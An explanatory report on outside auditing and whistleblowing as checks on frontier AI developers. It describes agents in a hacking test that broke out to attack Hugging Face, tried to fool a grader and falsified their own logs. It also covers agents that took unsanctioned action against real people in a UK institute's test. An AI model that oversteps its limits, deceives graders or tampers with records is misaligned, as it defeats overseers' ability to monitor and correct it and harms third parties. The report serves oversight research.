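# Independent Scrutiny of Frontier AI as a Coordination Good

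## What does it mean to call AI scrutiny a coordination good?

Independent scrutiny of artificial intelligence (AI) is the examination of an AI developer by people it does not control, including auditors, whistleblowers, academic critics and anyone who checks a published test result. "Coordination good" is a term from political science for a public good, such as a free press, that helps a ruler's opponents to organise. An argument about AI safety connects the two. According to this argument, an AI catastrophe is less likely where outsiders can examine developers, and they can do so only where they have freedoms that autocrats prefer to withhold. If so, a dictatorship could have the same money, chips and engineers as a democracy and still be a more dangerous place to build AI.

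Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose models at a given time and the companies that build them. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) defines frontier systems as those no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of capability tests. It uses capability rather than computing power or spending because capability is more directly related to risk, and it adds that people understand the newest systems least.

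A catastrophic risk is a risk of harm on the scale of mass deaths or lasting loss of human control. *Catalyzing Crisis* (Drexel and Withers, 2024), a report from the Center for a New American Security, gives as examples AI-assisted biological weapons, a financial meltdown triggered by trading systems, and an accidental exchange of fire started by automated military command systems. It defines a catastrophe as an event that requires the highest level of state response and initially exceeds it, whereas an existential event overwhelms every state and ends in extinction or the irreversible collapse of civilisation.

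Scrutiny comes in four main kinds. In a third-party audit, an outside body uses non-public information to check a developer's safety claims and practices. In whistleblowing, an insider reports danger or wrongdoing to an authority, an outside body or the public. Developers and outside testers can also publish the results of evaluations, which are structured tests of what a model can do or tends to do. Finally, independent experts can criticise what a developer has said or released, often with no more access than a customer has.

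### Winning coalitions and coordination goods

The political half of the argument draws on selectorate theory, which Bruce Bueno de Mesquita, Alastair Smith, Randolph Siverson and James Morrow set out in their 2003 book, *The Logic of Political Survival*. The theory centers on the winning coalition, the people whose support a leader needs to stay in power. This may be a few hundred generals, officials and relatives in an autocracy, but it is a large share of the voters in a democracy. *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change* (Bueno de Mesquita and Smith, 2008) gives the cost of keeping a coalition loyal as *pg* + *Wz*, where *g* is the quantity of public goods, which benefit everyone, *p* is their price, *W* is the number of supporters, and *z* is the private reward to each supporter. Only the cost of private rewards rises as the coalition grows. A ruler who needs 500 people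 can give each of them $100,000 for $50 million. Giving the same amount to 5 million voters would cost $500 billion, so a leader who needs that many has to win them with public goods such as roads, schools and security instead.

Researchers dispute how much coalition size explains on its own. The 2003 book based its measure of coalition size largely on a standard democracy score, so the two are correlated, and its statistical method attributed their shared effects to coalition size. Clarke and Stone (2006), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, reran the tests with democracy as an ordinary control variable, and most of the important findings disappeared. In the test on government spending, the estimated effect of a larger coalition went from +2.32 to −4.47, the reverse of the prediction. The theory's founders responded with their own retest in 2008. The dispute has limited bearing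 on the argument about AI, which depends on autocrats having a motive to restrict certain freedoms. They can have that motive whether coalition size explains it or is only a proxy for democracy.

*Development and Democracy* (Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, 2005), a Foreign Affairs essay reprinted by the Hoover Institution as *Richer but Not Freer*, described that motive. Economic growth brings cities, better communications and more graduates, which make it easier for an opposition to form, yet China and Russia had grown richer without growing freer. Bueno de Mesquita and Downs argued that rulers had learned to be selective about which public goods they provide. Opponents who want power have to spread information, recruit members, choose leaders and agree on a strategy. Coordination goods are the public goods that critically affect their ability to do these things but have "relatively little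 impact on economic growth".

The essay names four coordination goods. The first is political rights, including free speech and the rights to organise and to demonstrate peacefully. The second is a wider group of human rights, including freedom from arbitrary arrest and physical abuse, and freedom to travel. The third is a diverse and largely unregulated press. The fourth is accessible higher education, which teaches people how to organise and enlarges the pool of possible rivals to the ruler.

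Core public goods include transport, health care, primary schooling and national defence. Withholding them damages the economy and angers the public, while supplying them gives a ruler's opponents rather little help. The Hoover Institution reprint gives the example of Fidel Castro, who risked nothing politically by improving Cuban health care. Coordination goods generally cost no more than other public goods, so expense does not explain why rulers treat them differently. Some cost more to suppress than to allow, as when a government jams free broadcasters and then has to produce propaganda to fill the gap. In the technical literature, however, Bueno de Mesquita and Smith use "core public goods" for the opposite category, the freedoms that help people to organise.

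### Common knowledge

A free press matters a great deal to an opposition, even when most people already know what is wrong with their government. The usual explanation in game theory is that people need common knowledge to act together. A fact is common knowledge when everyone knows it, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on. In practice, the second step matters most, when each person learns that the others know too.

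Suppose that 300 engineers at an AI company have each privately seen a bad test result that managers buried. Each would sign a letter of protest if 50 colleagues also signed, and would otherwise keep quiet, because a lone signatory would lose their job and change nothing. Nobody signs, because nobody can tell whether the others have seen the result. Then a newspaper prints it on a front page that the whole company reads. The engineers learn nothing new about the test, but each now knows that the other 299 know about it too, so they can gather enough signatures for the letter.

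The term helps to explain Bueno de Mesquita and Downs's list, though they do not use it. Newspapers, demonstrations and open meetings all turn private opinions into shared ones. The term also helps to explain why a ruler can care as much about whether a safety finding is published as about its content. The ruler learns the same thing from a confidential report as from a published one, but publication also lets every worried citizen see how many other people now have grounds to worry.

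### The argument in five steps

Set out in order, with the conclusion last, the argument runs as follows.

1. AI developers, and the rulers above them, miss or hide some of the dangers of their systems.
2. Independent scrutiny finds dangers that they would miss or hide.
3. Independent scrutiny needs freedom of information and freedom of association.
4. Autocrats restrict those freedoms.
5. Autocracies will therefore be worse than democracies at preventing AI catastrophe.

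Brundage and colleagues make step 1's claim about developers and give two reasons for it. First, companies can only partly foresee what their systems will do in the world, and teams that get on well tend to talk themselves out of their doubts. Second, companies want to release their products, which puts pressure on safety staff to narrow their tests or sign off early. Neither reason depends on the form of government. The claim about rulers comes from people who study China. In *Interview with Drexel and Kelley on Chinese AI*, Hannah Kelley, then a researcher at CNAS, told Joe Webster that Beijing takes more care to hide accidents than to avoid them.

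Brundage and colleagues offer brief but direct evidence for step 2. The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested models before release and found safety problems, which the developers then fixed. This is good evidence that people outside a company see problems the company has missed. It is weaker evidence for the argument as a whole, because both testers are government bodies, and an autocrat can set up a state testing institute too.

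The argument depends most on step 3, which has the least direct support. Kelley's case for it rests on public health. Chinese doctors and journalists who raised the alarm about COVID in Wuhan, SARS in 2002 and HIV-contaminated blood in the 1990s were harassed, detained or discredited. Kelley said in the interview with Joe Webster that whistleblowers in China have "essentially no protections" and seldom reach the public anyway, so anyone deciding whether to speak can expect a heavy penalty and little effect. That reasoning should also apply to an engineer at an AI company, but it applies less well to auditors. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to be free of political as well as commercial influence, which sounds like step 3. But they also argue that publicity alone is not enough, because many of the important details are rightly confidential. They would let auditors give the full report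 to a company's board and sometimes to regulators, while the public gets a summary. This kind of scrutiny depends much less on a free press than whistleblowing does.

Step 4 is the least controversial. Besides Bueno de Mesquita and Downs, The Ideas Letter's *Shooting the Suns* describes the pattern in China, where personal freedoms grew immensely with the private economy while the authorities strictly controlled the media, academia and online expression and allowed no independent organising. The pattern is not fading, since the latest findings from V-Dem, a research institute that rates political regimes, show that many of the world's 92 autocracies are becoming more repressive (Fortune, 2026).

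The conclusion has had well-known defenders, nearly all of them writing about China. In *China Is Flirting With AI Catastrophe* (Foreign Affairs, 2023), Drexel and Kelley opened with Chernobyl, where authoritarian bungling made a failure of simple safety measures worse. A year later, Drexel and Withers wrote that an AI catastrophe had an "outsized likelihood" of starting in China, and gave censorship of information about accidents as one reason. In *Promethean Rivalry* (CNAS, 2025), Drexel still judged China's deficient safety culture the greatest danger of its kind, despite the government's regulations.

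Condoleezza Rice, the former US secretary of state, comes as close as anyone to making the whole argument. In Stanford Engineering's podcast episode *The future of emerging technologies*, Rice said that AI will bring mistakes and that it is better for them to happen in a democracy, with congressional hearings and investigative reporting, because China would hide them as it hid facts about COVID. Funds Society reported that at a 2026 event she added that nobody can predict all the problems AI will create. Rice concludes from this that America should regulate lightly and move fast, an approach that relies heavily on finding problems after they occur. Hearings and newspaper investigations mostly follow a disaster, which may be enough when a country can recover from the harm. Brundage and colleagues point out that oversight of other industries often began only after major disasters, and they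 argue that the greatest risks from AI call for more foresight.

No published work seems to state all five steps together or to apply the phrase "coordination goods" to AI. Selectorate theorists wrote about the survival of governments, the auditing literature is about companies, and the analysts of China reason from its record with accidents. The full argument is reconstructed from these sources, which leave a gap between steps 4 and 5. Freedom may be necessary for scrutiny but not enough to produce it, and a democracy with a free press gains little over an autocracy if it never asks its AI companies for anything. In *Existential Risk and Equal Political Liberty*, the philosophers Porter and Gibbons doubt on broader grounds that democracy always minimises existential risk.

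### Three claims under one name

"AI scrutiny is a coordination good" can mean at least three things, and different evidence would support or refute each one.

Taken literally, calling AI scrutiny a coordination good puts it in the same category as free speech and a free press. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith partly support this reading, because they count transparent government as a coordination good that helps citizens form a view of what their rulers are doing and act together if they dislike it. Where ministries and police forces run on frontier AI, a public account of how the models fail is partly an account of how the state behaves. But a coordination good is also supposed to have little effect on growth, and Brundage and colleagues expect audits to have a considerable one, since investors, insurers and corporate customers hesitate to rely on systems that nobody outside the developer has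 checked. If they are right, a ruler who forbids audits loses business, much as one who neglects the railways does. A technical audit also gives dissidents little to rally around. The literal reading therefore fits investigative journalism about AI far better than it fits laboratory tests.

A more modest claim, made in step 3, is that scrutiny depends on coordination goods, whatever its own political effects. Whistleblowers need protection from arbitrary arrest and an editor who is free to publish what they disclose. Critics need graduate training and then a university or association that the government doesn't run. An autocracy that obtained thorough, honest safety audits while suppressing its press and controlling its associations would be strong evidence against this claim.

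The remaining claim is about political spillover, the extent to which permitting safety scrutiny also helps a ruler's opponents to organise. People who come together over a dangerous technology acquire leaders, mailing lists and some practice in confronting officials, all of which they can use for other causes. Drexel recalls in the 2025 CNAS report that the movements against nuclear weapons became "a considerable political force" in American domestic politics and foreign policy. The case shows that fear of a technology can draw people into politics, but these movements grew up in a country that allowed them to. It is therefore weaker evidence of how much an autocrat would risk by admitting a few dozen vetted auditors who report in private. If spillover were the only obstacle, a cautious ruler could keep the scrutiny small and secret and still get much of the benefit, but this would not work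 if scrutiny depends on the freedoms themselves.

A good deal of safety work raises none of these difficulties. The CNAS report of 2024 lists alignment (getting a model to pursue the goals its makers intend) and loss of control among the technical problems of AI safety. It treats safety culture and competitive pressure separately, as conditions in which people develop the technology. Rulers want models that obey their operators at least as much as companies do, and they can fund that research without giving opponents anything useful. There is some indirect evidence that this is happening in China. Carnegie Endowment (2025) examines CnAISDA, a network of Chinese institutions that advises the state on AI and represents the country abroad, and finds its leaders' claim of government support credible, though the exact relationship is unclear. *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026),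 a collection by MIRI, a research institute that works on AI risk, includes an official call to strengthen "detection and evaluation". However, research on obedience cannot fully replace scrutiny. An obedient model will also carry out the orders of a reckless operator, and a ruler who has paid for obedience has only the developer's word for it until somebody else tests the model.

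## What do outside auditors learn that developers do not report?

Most audits of frontier AI begin when a developer invites an auditor. Brundage and colleagues write that the two usually negotiate a new confidential contract for each audit, which gives the developer a large say in the timing, the scope and the publication of the results. They estimate that only a few hundred specialists do this work full-time, most of them at a handful of nonprofits and government institutes.

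### How an audit works

Once the two sides have agreed terms, the auditor needs at least "black-box" access, which lets it send a model questions and read the answers, as a customer does but in far greater volume. With "white-box" access, the auditor can also inspect the model's internal workings. Auditors often ask for a version of the model without safeguards, to see how much harm it could do if the safeguards failed. They may also want incident reports, minutes of meetings, records of how the company used its computing power, and interviews with staff. A company worried about its secrets can make auditors work on its premises or on devices it monitors.

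The auditor then checks the company's claims against the evidence, and its practices against its own policies, the law and industry best practice. Brundage and colleagues want audits to cover deliberate misuse, unintended model behaviour, theft of models or data, and social harms such as addiction. They also want auditors to examine the whole company, because one part can give a false picture of the rest. A released model may pass every test while a more dangerous one runs inside the company, or the company may change the released model a week after the audit.

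Before an audit report is published, the company sees a draft, corrects factual errors and asks for cuts. Some cuts protect trade secrets or security, but the company can also use them to remove embarrassing findings. Brundage and colleagues propose sending disputes about redaction to an arbitrator, or to a standard-setting body once one exists.

### Four levels of assurance

An auditor can report finding no serious problems after three weeks of questioning a model or after three years inside a company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels (AALs) so that readers can tell such audits apart. Auditors take less on trust at each higher level.

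| Level | Duration | What the auditor can see | What the audit can still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited assurance | Weeks to a few months | Black-box access to several versions of a model; a few internal documents; interviews with key staff | Any deliberate concealment; gaps between documents and practice | $300,000–$600,000 |
| AAL-2, moderate assurance | Months at least | Some of the model's internals; samples of training and testing logs; past incidents; staff in several departments | Secret training runs; long-running concealment; sophisticated fraud | $1 million or more |
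| AAL-3, high assurance | Several years | All models, records and relevant staff, with continuous monitoring | Deception that corrupts the monitoring itself or involves several parties | Several million dollars a year |
| AAL-4, very high assurance | Continuous | Tamper-evident records across the company's hardware; facilities, at short notice | Methods of evasion that nobody has yet thought of | Several million dollars a year |

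At AAL-1, the auditor largely relies on what the company says about itself, and can conclude only that they found no glaring problems in one system. An AAL-2 auditor reruns a sample of the company's own evaluations and confirms that the model under test is the one customers use, which is enough to expose carelessness and cherry-picked results. An AAL-3 auditor has the authority to examine any decision, and someone other than the company must pay them. An AAL-4 auditor assumes that a rich and determined company is trying to cheat. Brundage and colleagues think governments might need AAL-4 audits to verify an agreement between the United States and China.

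In January 2026, they wrote that only AAL-1 was achievable. They expected AAL-2 to become practical by the middle of the year and gave 2027 as an uncertain and optimistic date for the upper two levels. Today's audits are therefore much better at catching mistakes than lies, so they give only limited support to the wider argument, which is partly about developers who hide what they know.

AAL-4, the most technical form of audit, would also depend partly on insiders willing to risk speaking up. Brundage and colleagues include rewards for employees who disclose theft or unrecorded use of computing power, alongside surprise inspections and hardware checks.

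### The Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of two of its models, the publicly available GPT-5.6 Sol and an internal research model. It ran them as agents, which pursue a task over many steps without a person directing each one. In the test, ExploitGym, each agent had to break into a target program through one specified flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text as proof. OpenAI intended the agents to work alone, with no access to the internet or to each other. Many of them instead found one another through a shared internal service, turned it into a message board, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets.

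Hugging Face announced an intrusion on 16 July. OpenAI contacted the company the next day as a worried customer, traced the attack to its own agents on 20 July and said so publicly on 21 July. According to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations*, OpenAI explained that the models were trying to get the solutions to their test, while Hugging Face counted roughly 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days. OpenAI staff described the message board at a security conference on 5 August, but the public still had no figure for the number of agents.

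By then three outsiders were investigating. Hjalmar Wijk and Ajeya Cotra came from METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models for dangerous abilities, and Ryan Greenblatt came from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Their account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). OpenAI set the period they would examine as 26 June to 13 July, though nearly all the material dated from 7 July or later. The investigators and OpenAI agreed on seven questions, which covered the models, their instructions, the sequence of events, the agents' reasoning, concealment, collaboration, and, at OpenAI's request, whether the test itself had contributed. The agreement excluded how the behaviour arose in training, whether it belonged to a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards worked, and how well the company had responded.

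The investigators expected to spend two days on site but spent six, over three visits. OpenAI first gave them about 80 transcripts, which are logs of an agent's actions and written reasoning, and later about 200 more. It had selected these by searching for signs of the intrusion, so the investigators could not tell how much the search had missed. On their second visit, they tested this by drawing 100 messages at random from the board and looking for the agent that had written each one. Fifteen of the messages concerned the attack on Hugging Face, and the investigators could match only three of those to agents in their transcripts.

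OpenAI repeated the exercise with a larger sample and concluded that the collection held roughly 30% of the relevant activity. It then invited the team back and supplied about 1,200 transcripts selected by a simple search much like one the team had proposed. The team already had some of these transcripts. This time they traced 93 of 100 random messages to the exact action that produced them, and believed they had found the agent behind six more.

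The investigators learned only on the third visit that some agents had successfully falsified parts of the record of their own actions. If the work had ended after two days, METR would have published a report that was based on a minority of the evidence and lacked this discovery.

Roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the board. About 700 joined the attack, including over 90% of the 533 that had already spent at least four hours on the board when the attack began. The internal research model powered about 95% of the agents involved. The agents often acknowledged in their written reasoning that Hugging Face was outside their task. One agent declined to join and a few others held back from particular steps, but ethical doubts rarely changed what the agents did. A search of every transcript found between three and six agents that had considered alerting a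 human, and none of them did so.

METR also revised the explanation of why the agents attacked. Within hours of finding one another, the agents had worked out how to produce the hidden text for any of the tasks, so they had little need to steal solutions. But they expected an automated scorer to read their logs and fail them for not having used the specified flaw. They broke into Hugging Face mainly to learn how that scorer worked so they could fool it. OpenAI had never built such a scorer. The correction matters because a company that thinks its agents wanted the answers will secure the answers, and that won't stop agents from trying to deceive whoever grades them.

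### Two reports on the same day

OpenAI published its own technical report on 26 August, the same day as METR, which had not seen it beforehand. OpenAI's report did not include the number of agents involved. The Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026) reports that the company agreed METR's figure was accurate, and that the attack involved far more than the one or two agents people had imagined. OpenAI gave the simpler explanation for the agents' motive, that they were looking for solutions online.

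The two accounts also differ on whether the agents managed to tamper with their records. OpenAI wrote that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs that its graders and monitors see. METR found falsified entries in at least 96 of about 1,300 transcripts that OpenAI supplied. The falsifications were small, obvious trials, and METR saw no case of an agent rewriting its earlier history. Even so, the two statements are hard to reconcile unless OpenAI's monitors read a different record from the one METR received.

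OpenAI, however, disclosed far more than the auditors did about the events before the attack. It said that agents began leaving each other messages during training in May, and that one of its teams noticed some of this around 26 May. On 27 June a security alert led staff to a test in which agents were using the shared service as a message board. The on-call responders advised that there was no need to stop it. On 5 July staff discovered that agents had taken administrator-level control of the service. OpenAI made repairs and restarted its cyber tests on 7 July, and the agents were inside Hugging Face by 11 July. The report also described how agents gained wide control over part of OpenAI's own research infrastructure on 19 July, after METR's period had ended.

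The facts most awkward for OpenAI's management therefore came from OpenAI. METR could not have supplied them because the terms kept its team from examining the company's earlier decisions. It is impossible to know whether OpenAI would have been as frank if Hugging Face had kept quiet about the intrusion and no outsiders had been about to publish. OpenAI's disclosure was still limited. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) noted that OpenAI's report left out the prompt it had given the agents and was less technical than Hugging Face's July report, which included code and evidence from Hugging Face's systems.

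Critics welcomed the investigation but objected to its terms. OpenAI had chosen the dates, approved the questions and kept the right to redact anything not already public. It would also decide whether to invite METR the next time something went wrong. Some critics wanted investigators to have the same standing as US air crash investigators, with access that does not depend on a company's goodwill.

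METR's staff acknowledged that a harsh report might discourage companies from letting outsiders in again, and that this had affected judgement calls during drafting and redaction, though they stood by their conclusions. OpenAI let METR publish thirty verbatim extracts from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than a hundred in METR's private report, and removed some details of how it had trained the research model. METR stated at the top of its report that, apart from cuts it had marked, OpenAI had removed nothing important to the conclusions. Readers can't check this themselves, but they are at least relying on METR's word rather than OpenAI's.

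The investigators were just as open about the weaknesses of their methods. Many transcripts were millions of tokens (word fragments) long, too long for three people to read, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had taken part in the attack. These analyst agents made errors that went unnoticed for some time, and they tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were studying. One summary did not make clear that an agent had acted deceptively when it used stolen credentials to submit a malicious change to private code under a harmless-sounding description. METR could not rule out that the model had lied in its analysis. The team also could not run the research model behind most of the attack, because OpenAI had blocked access to it, even for its own researchers.

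On the scale proposed by Brundage and colleagues, the investigation falls between AAL-1 and AAL-2. The team had raw transcripts and spoke with nine researchers, which is more access than an AAL-1 auditor would expect. But AAL-2 calls for months of work across a company's practices, and the team had six days and relied on OpenAI's assurance that nobody had redacted the transcripts. METR had asked for more in July. According to The Decoder, METR wanted investigators of serious incidents to be able to run the models involved and search the training data, and it expected a full inquiry to take weeks or months.

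Outsiders can also compare companies, which no developer can do. OpenAI had excluded the question of a wider pattern, but METR had already partly answered it. In May 2026 METR published a study based on non-public information from Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. The Decoder reported that the study documented 44 incidents in which agents had deliberately acted against their users' intentions, some by escaping from test environments or hiding what they had done. OpenAI could have reported its own share of these incidents, but it could not have known how its record compared with its competitors' records.

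### A public body reports on its own test

The UK AI Security Institute, which gets access to models under voluntary agreements with the major labs (Shepparton News), had its own incident in the same month. On 28 July 2026 it noticed unusual transfers of data out of its systems. According to Infosecurity Magazine's *Frontier Models Engage in Unsanctioned Behavior During Testing*, agents in 10 of 122 runs of a cybersecurity test had taken unauthorised action against real people and organisations. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. Dunton (2026), in *AI Security Institute flags ‘unsanctioned incident’ during cyber testing*, described agents that tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and created false identities to press its maintainer to accept it. The institute's technical paper, which Willison (2026) quoted,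 stated that the attempts failed and that no harm was known to have followed.

The institute had to report on itself as well as on the models. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with internet access and some safety filters off. Out-Law, a legal news service, found that the institute's list of five possible contributing factors included its own choices, such as never explicitly telling the agents what they must not do online. The institute also admitted that it had not expected anything so severe, according to Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. This account was fairly candid and was published about a week after the discovery, but the institute, like OpenAI, was judging the adequacy of its own precautions.

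It was in a much stronger position to study the models. Because it had designed the test, it could rerun the scenario and change one element at a time, which METR could not do with OpenAI's research model. Rerunning it this way could help distinguish an agent that disregards harm to real people from one that thinks they are part of an exercise.

In its own tests, Anthropic found four incidents in which Claude reached the real internet, all in evaluations built by one outside partner. Each time, Claude's instructions described its environment as a simulation with no internet connection, but a configuration error had left it connected. Claude may therefore have been confused about what was real. The institute connected its agents to the internet on purpose, but Shepparton News reported that their scenario was also fictional, so they may have been confused too.

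### Does an auditor paid by the audited tell the truth?

METR took no fee from OpenAI, and British taxpayers fund the institute. In most industries the company under audit chooses and pays the auditor. Brundage and colleagues warn that such arrangements can decay into rubber-stamping, as they say happened in finance before the 2008 crisis. Even an honest auditor who hopes for another contract has a reason to give the client the benefit of the doubt.

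Some of the best evidence comes from a two-year field experiment on factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran it with the state's environmental regulator and published it in 2013 as *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*. Gujarat already required its most polluting plants to have a yearly audit, and each plant hired its own auditor. The economists randomly moved 233 of 473 plants to a different system and left the other 240 as they were.

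The new system changed the auditor's incentives in four ways. The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random instead of letting plants choose them. A central pool paid every auditor a fixed fee. Independent engineers repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants, a procedure known as a backcheck. In the second year, auditors also earned more if their readings were close to the engineers'.

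Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulates, the fine dust in chimney smoke. The repeat measurements put the true figure at 59%. The auditors' readings bunched just below the limit, which honest error would not explain. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a plant complied. The plants then reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, about a fifth of the typical spread between plants. The regulator had not introduced stricter limits, so plant managers seem to have responded to the likelihood that it would now learn their true emissions.

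The four changes were made together, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed. AI audits have at most some of them.

No frontier developer has its auditor assigned at random. OpenAI chose to work with METR, and Reuters reported in December 2026 that six companies had agreed under a White House accord to hire outside auditors by the end of that month. If the companies choose those auditors themselves, they will be using the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Brundage and colleagues would settle for standard contract terms, public disclosure of financial ties, and waiting periods for people who move between auditors and developers.

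Independent funding, from philanthropists and governments, is more common. METR did accept free use of OpenAI's models for the investigation, which it valued at about $400,000, but it used this access for the analysis itself. Brundage and colleagues suggest that insurers, an industry levy or a fund run by a regulator could pay for audits on a larger scale.

Hardly anyone rechecks auditors' work. The UK incident may come closest, since Anthropic said it would assess the institute's transcripts itself, though Anthropic is hardly neutral. Brundage and colleagues want an oversight body like the one that inspects the auditors of American public companies, and suggest that it might have a second auditor repeat some of the work. Nobody could fully repeat METR's investigation unless OpenAI unlocked its research model.

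Paying auditors for accuracy would be even harder, because someone has to know the right answer. A second engineer can check a chimney reading by putting a probe in the same chimney and comparing both readings with the legal limit, but no comparable instrument exists for checking METR's finding that the agents rarely tried to deceive humans.

A more important difference is that the plants in Gujarat had to admit an auditor, whereas AI developers mostly choose whether to. The reform removed the auditor's financial dependence on the plant, and METR has already removed most of its own by refusing fees. But METR still depends on the company for access, and its staff admitted that this weighed on them as they wrote. A legal right of access would solve that problem, but changing how auditors are paid would not.

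An autocrat could adopt nearly all of these measures, because random assignment, central payment and backchecks require a regulator that has authority over companies and wants to know the truth. In Gujarat, the pollution readings went to officials, not to newspapers. But the old audits had looked satisfactory on paper, and officials and the public learned how false they were because the state let four academics measure the smoke again and publish their findings.

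## What can employees reveal, and what protects them?

The terms of METR's investigation excluded the decisions OpenAI made before its agents attacked Hugging Face, but some OpenAI employees already knew about those decisions. In October 2026, twenty Democratic members of the US House of Representatives wrote to the company that two employees had warned executives months before the attack that OpenAI was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. The executives answered that quick testing was necessary to keep releases on schedule. The lawmakers took this account from The New York Times, according to *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026), and complained that OpenAI had left the warnings out of its reply to an earlier letter.

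If the account is right, the two employees saw the weakness before any incident occurred. An auditor who arrives later can read logs of the tests a company ran, but may never hear about a test that a manager cancelled to save a week. Employees also know which records exist, so they can tell an auditor what to ask for. Their knowledge is also incomplete, since an engineer worried about one safeguard may not know that another team is already replacing it.

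What employees know often stays inside the company. OpenAI's agents hijacked a German wiki site. The company reportedly knew about this for months, and the public learned of it only when independent researchers found out, according to *OpenAI's safety firings raise awkward questions* (Nolan, 2026).

### How often do employees uncover wrongdoing?

The best-known figures come from *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?* (2010), in which the economists Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales traced how 216 alleged frauds at large American companies came to light between 1996 and 2004. Employees accounted for 17% of detections, the media and industry regulators for 13% each, auditors for 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices American financial markets, for 7%.

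In 82% of the cases with a named employee, that person said that after exposing the fraud they had lost their job, left under pressure or had their duties changed. The prospect of a financial reward seems to have made employees more willing to take that risk. Employees detected 41% of frauds in health care but only 14% in other industries. Federal law lets people who expose fraud against the government claim a share of the money it recovers, and this applies to much of health care because the government pays a large part of America's medical bills.

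Accounting fraud is illegal and leaves false figures in a company's books, whereas an AI employee who thinks a model test is unsafe is making a forecast about something that may be lawful. Rewards would also need a different source of money, because a disaster that never happens produces no fines to share. And the economists could count only the frauds that came to light, so nobody knows how many others employees saw and did not report.

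Employees may matter more in AI because investors and journalists can study a listed company's accounts but have nothing comparable for a model that a developer has not released. Employees' share of detections could therefore be well above 17%, though nobody has measured it.

### Contracts, shares and dismissal

Employees of AI companies have often signed agreements that restrict what they can say. A confidentiality agreement forbids them to share the company's private information. A non-disparagement agreement forbids them to criticize the company, even if they reveal nothing secret. Companies can use equity, or shares in the company, to enforce both agreements, because many AI staff receive much of their pay in this form.

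Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who left OpenAI in 2024, refused to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement. He risked losing nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). The law offered him little help, but OpenAI backed down after journalists reported on its agreements.

In June 2024, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published the open letter *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*. They said confidentiality agreements stopped them from voicing their concerns. They wrote that ordinary whistleblower laws did not help because those laws cover reports of illegal acts, and many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to stop using non-disparagement agreements to suppress criticism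 about risk. They also asked for an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and an independent organisation with relevant expertise, and for a promise not to punish people who went public after other routes had failed.

The letter disappointed readers who expected revelations. Platformer's *What aren't the OpenAI whistleblowers saying?* found only one specific complaint from Kokotajlo in the newspaper article that accompanied the letter. He said that, in the view of some staff, Microsoft had added a new GPT-4 model to its Bing search engine before testing it properly. Microsoft denied this at the time. In CASMI's *The Open Letter*, a critic objected that the signatories had written about their contracts instead of dangers such as misinformation and loss of control. Platformer suggested that those contracts may have forbidden them to say more. Outsiders cannot easily tell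 whether a silent employee has nothing to report or is not allowed to speak.

Companies can drop a bad contract under pressure, but retaliation is harder to prevent because an employer can always give another reason for a dismissal. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a risky product launch and raising concerns about child safety. The company said the firing was unrelated to her objections and accused her of sexual discrimination against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues observe that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such cases. An employer with a genuine reason for dismissing a critic would also struggle to prove that the reason was genuine.

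In an earlier case, OpenAI dismissed the researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner in 2024. He said the company had accused him of leaking after he sent a safety document to outside researchers for comment. thezvi cautioned in *OpenAI #8* that the details of the dismissal came from Aschenbrenner.

### The dismissals of October 2026

A similar dispute became public on 1 October 2026, when The Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff. Two of them, Tomek Korbak and Mikita Balesni, had worked on the company's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, and Korbak had been METR's technical contact. The third, Jasmine Wang, was a programme manager. OpenAI said the three had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures" (Forlini, 2026, *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members*).

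*The White House wants AI companies to police themselves* (Koch, 2026) dates the dismissals to two days after OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House accord on 29 September. The accord committed the company to working with an outside auditor or evaluator. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had called it "a great idea" to give independent evaluators the same kind of access as employees. Koch, who works to help AI whistleblowers, presents the case as one of broken promises.

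On 8 October the three researchers published a four-page letter to OpenAI's safety committees. They denied leaking concerns about the company's ability to monitor its new Astra model, which The Information had reported on 1 September, and denied dealing with outsiders beyond what their jobs required. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), which draws on reporting by TechCrunch and CNBC, quotes them as saying that internal policies "were being developed in real time" during the Hugging Face investigation. They wrote that Balesni had kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details from material before sharing it. They feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal to justify ending its work with METR or giving auditors less access.

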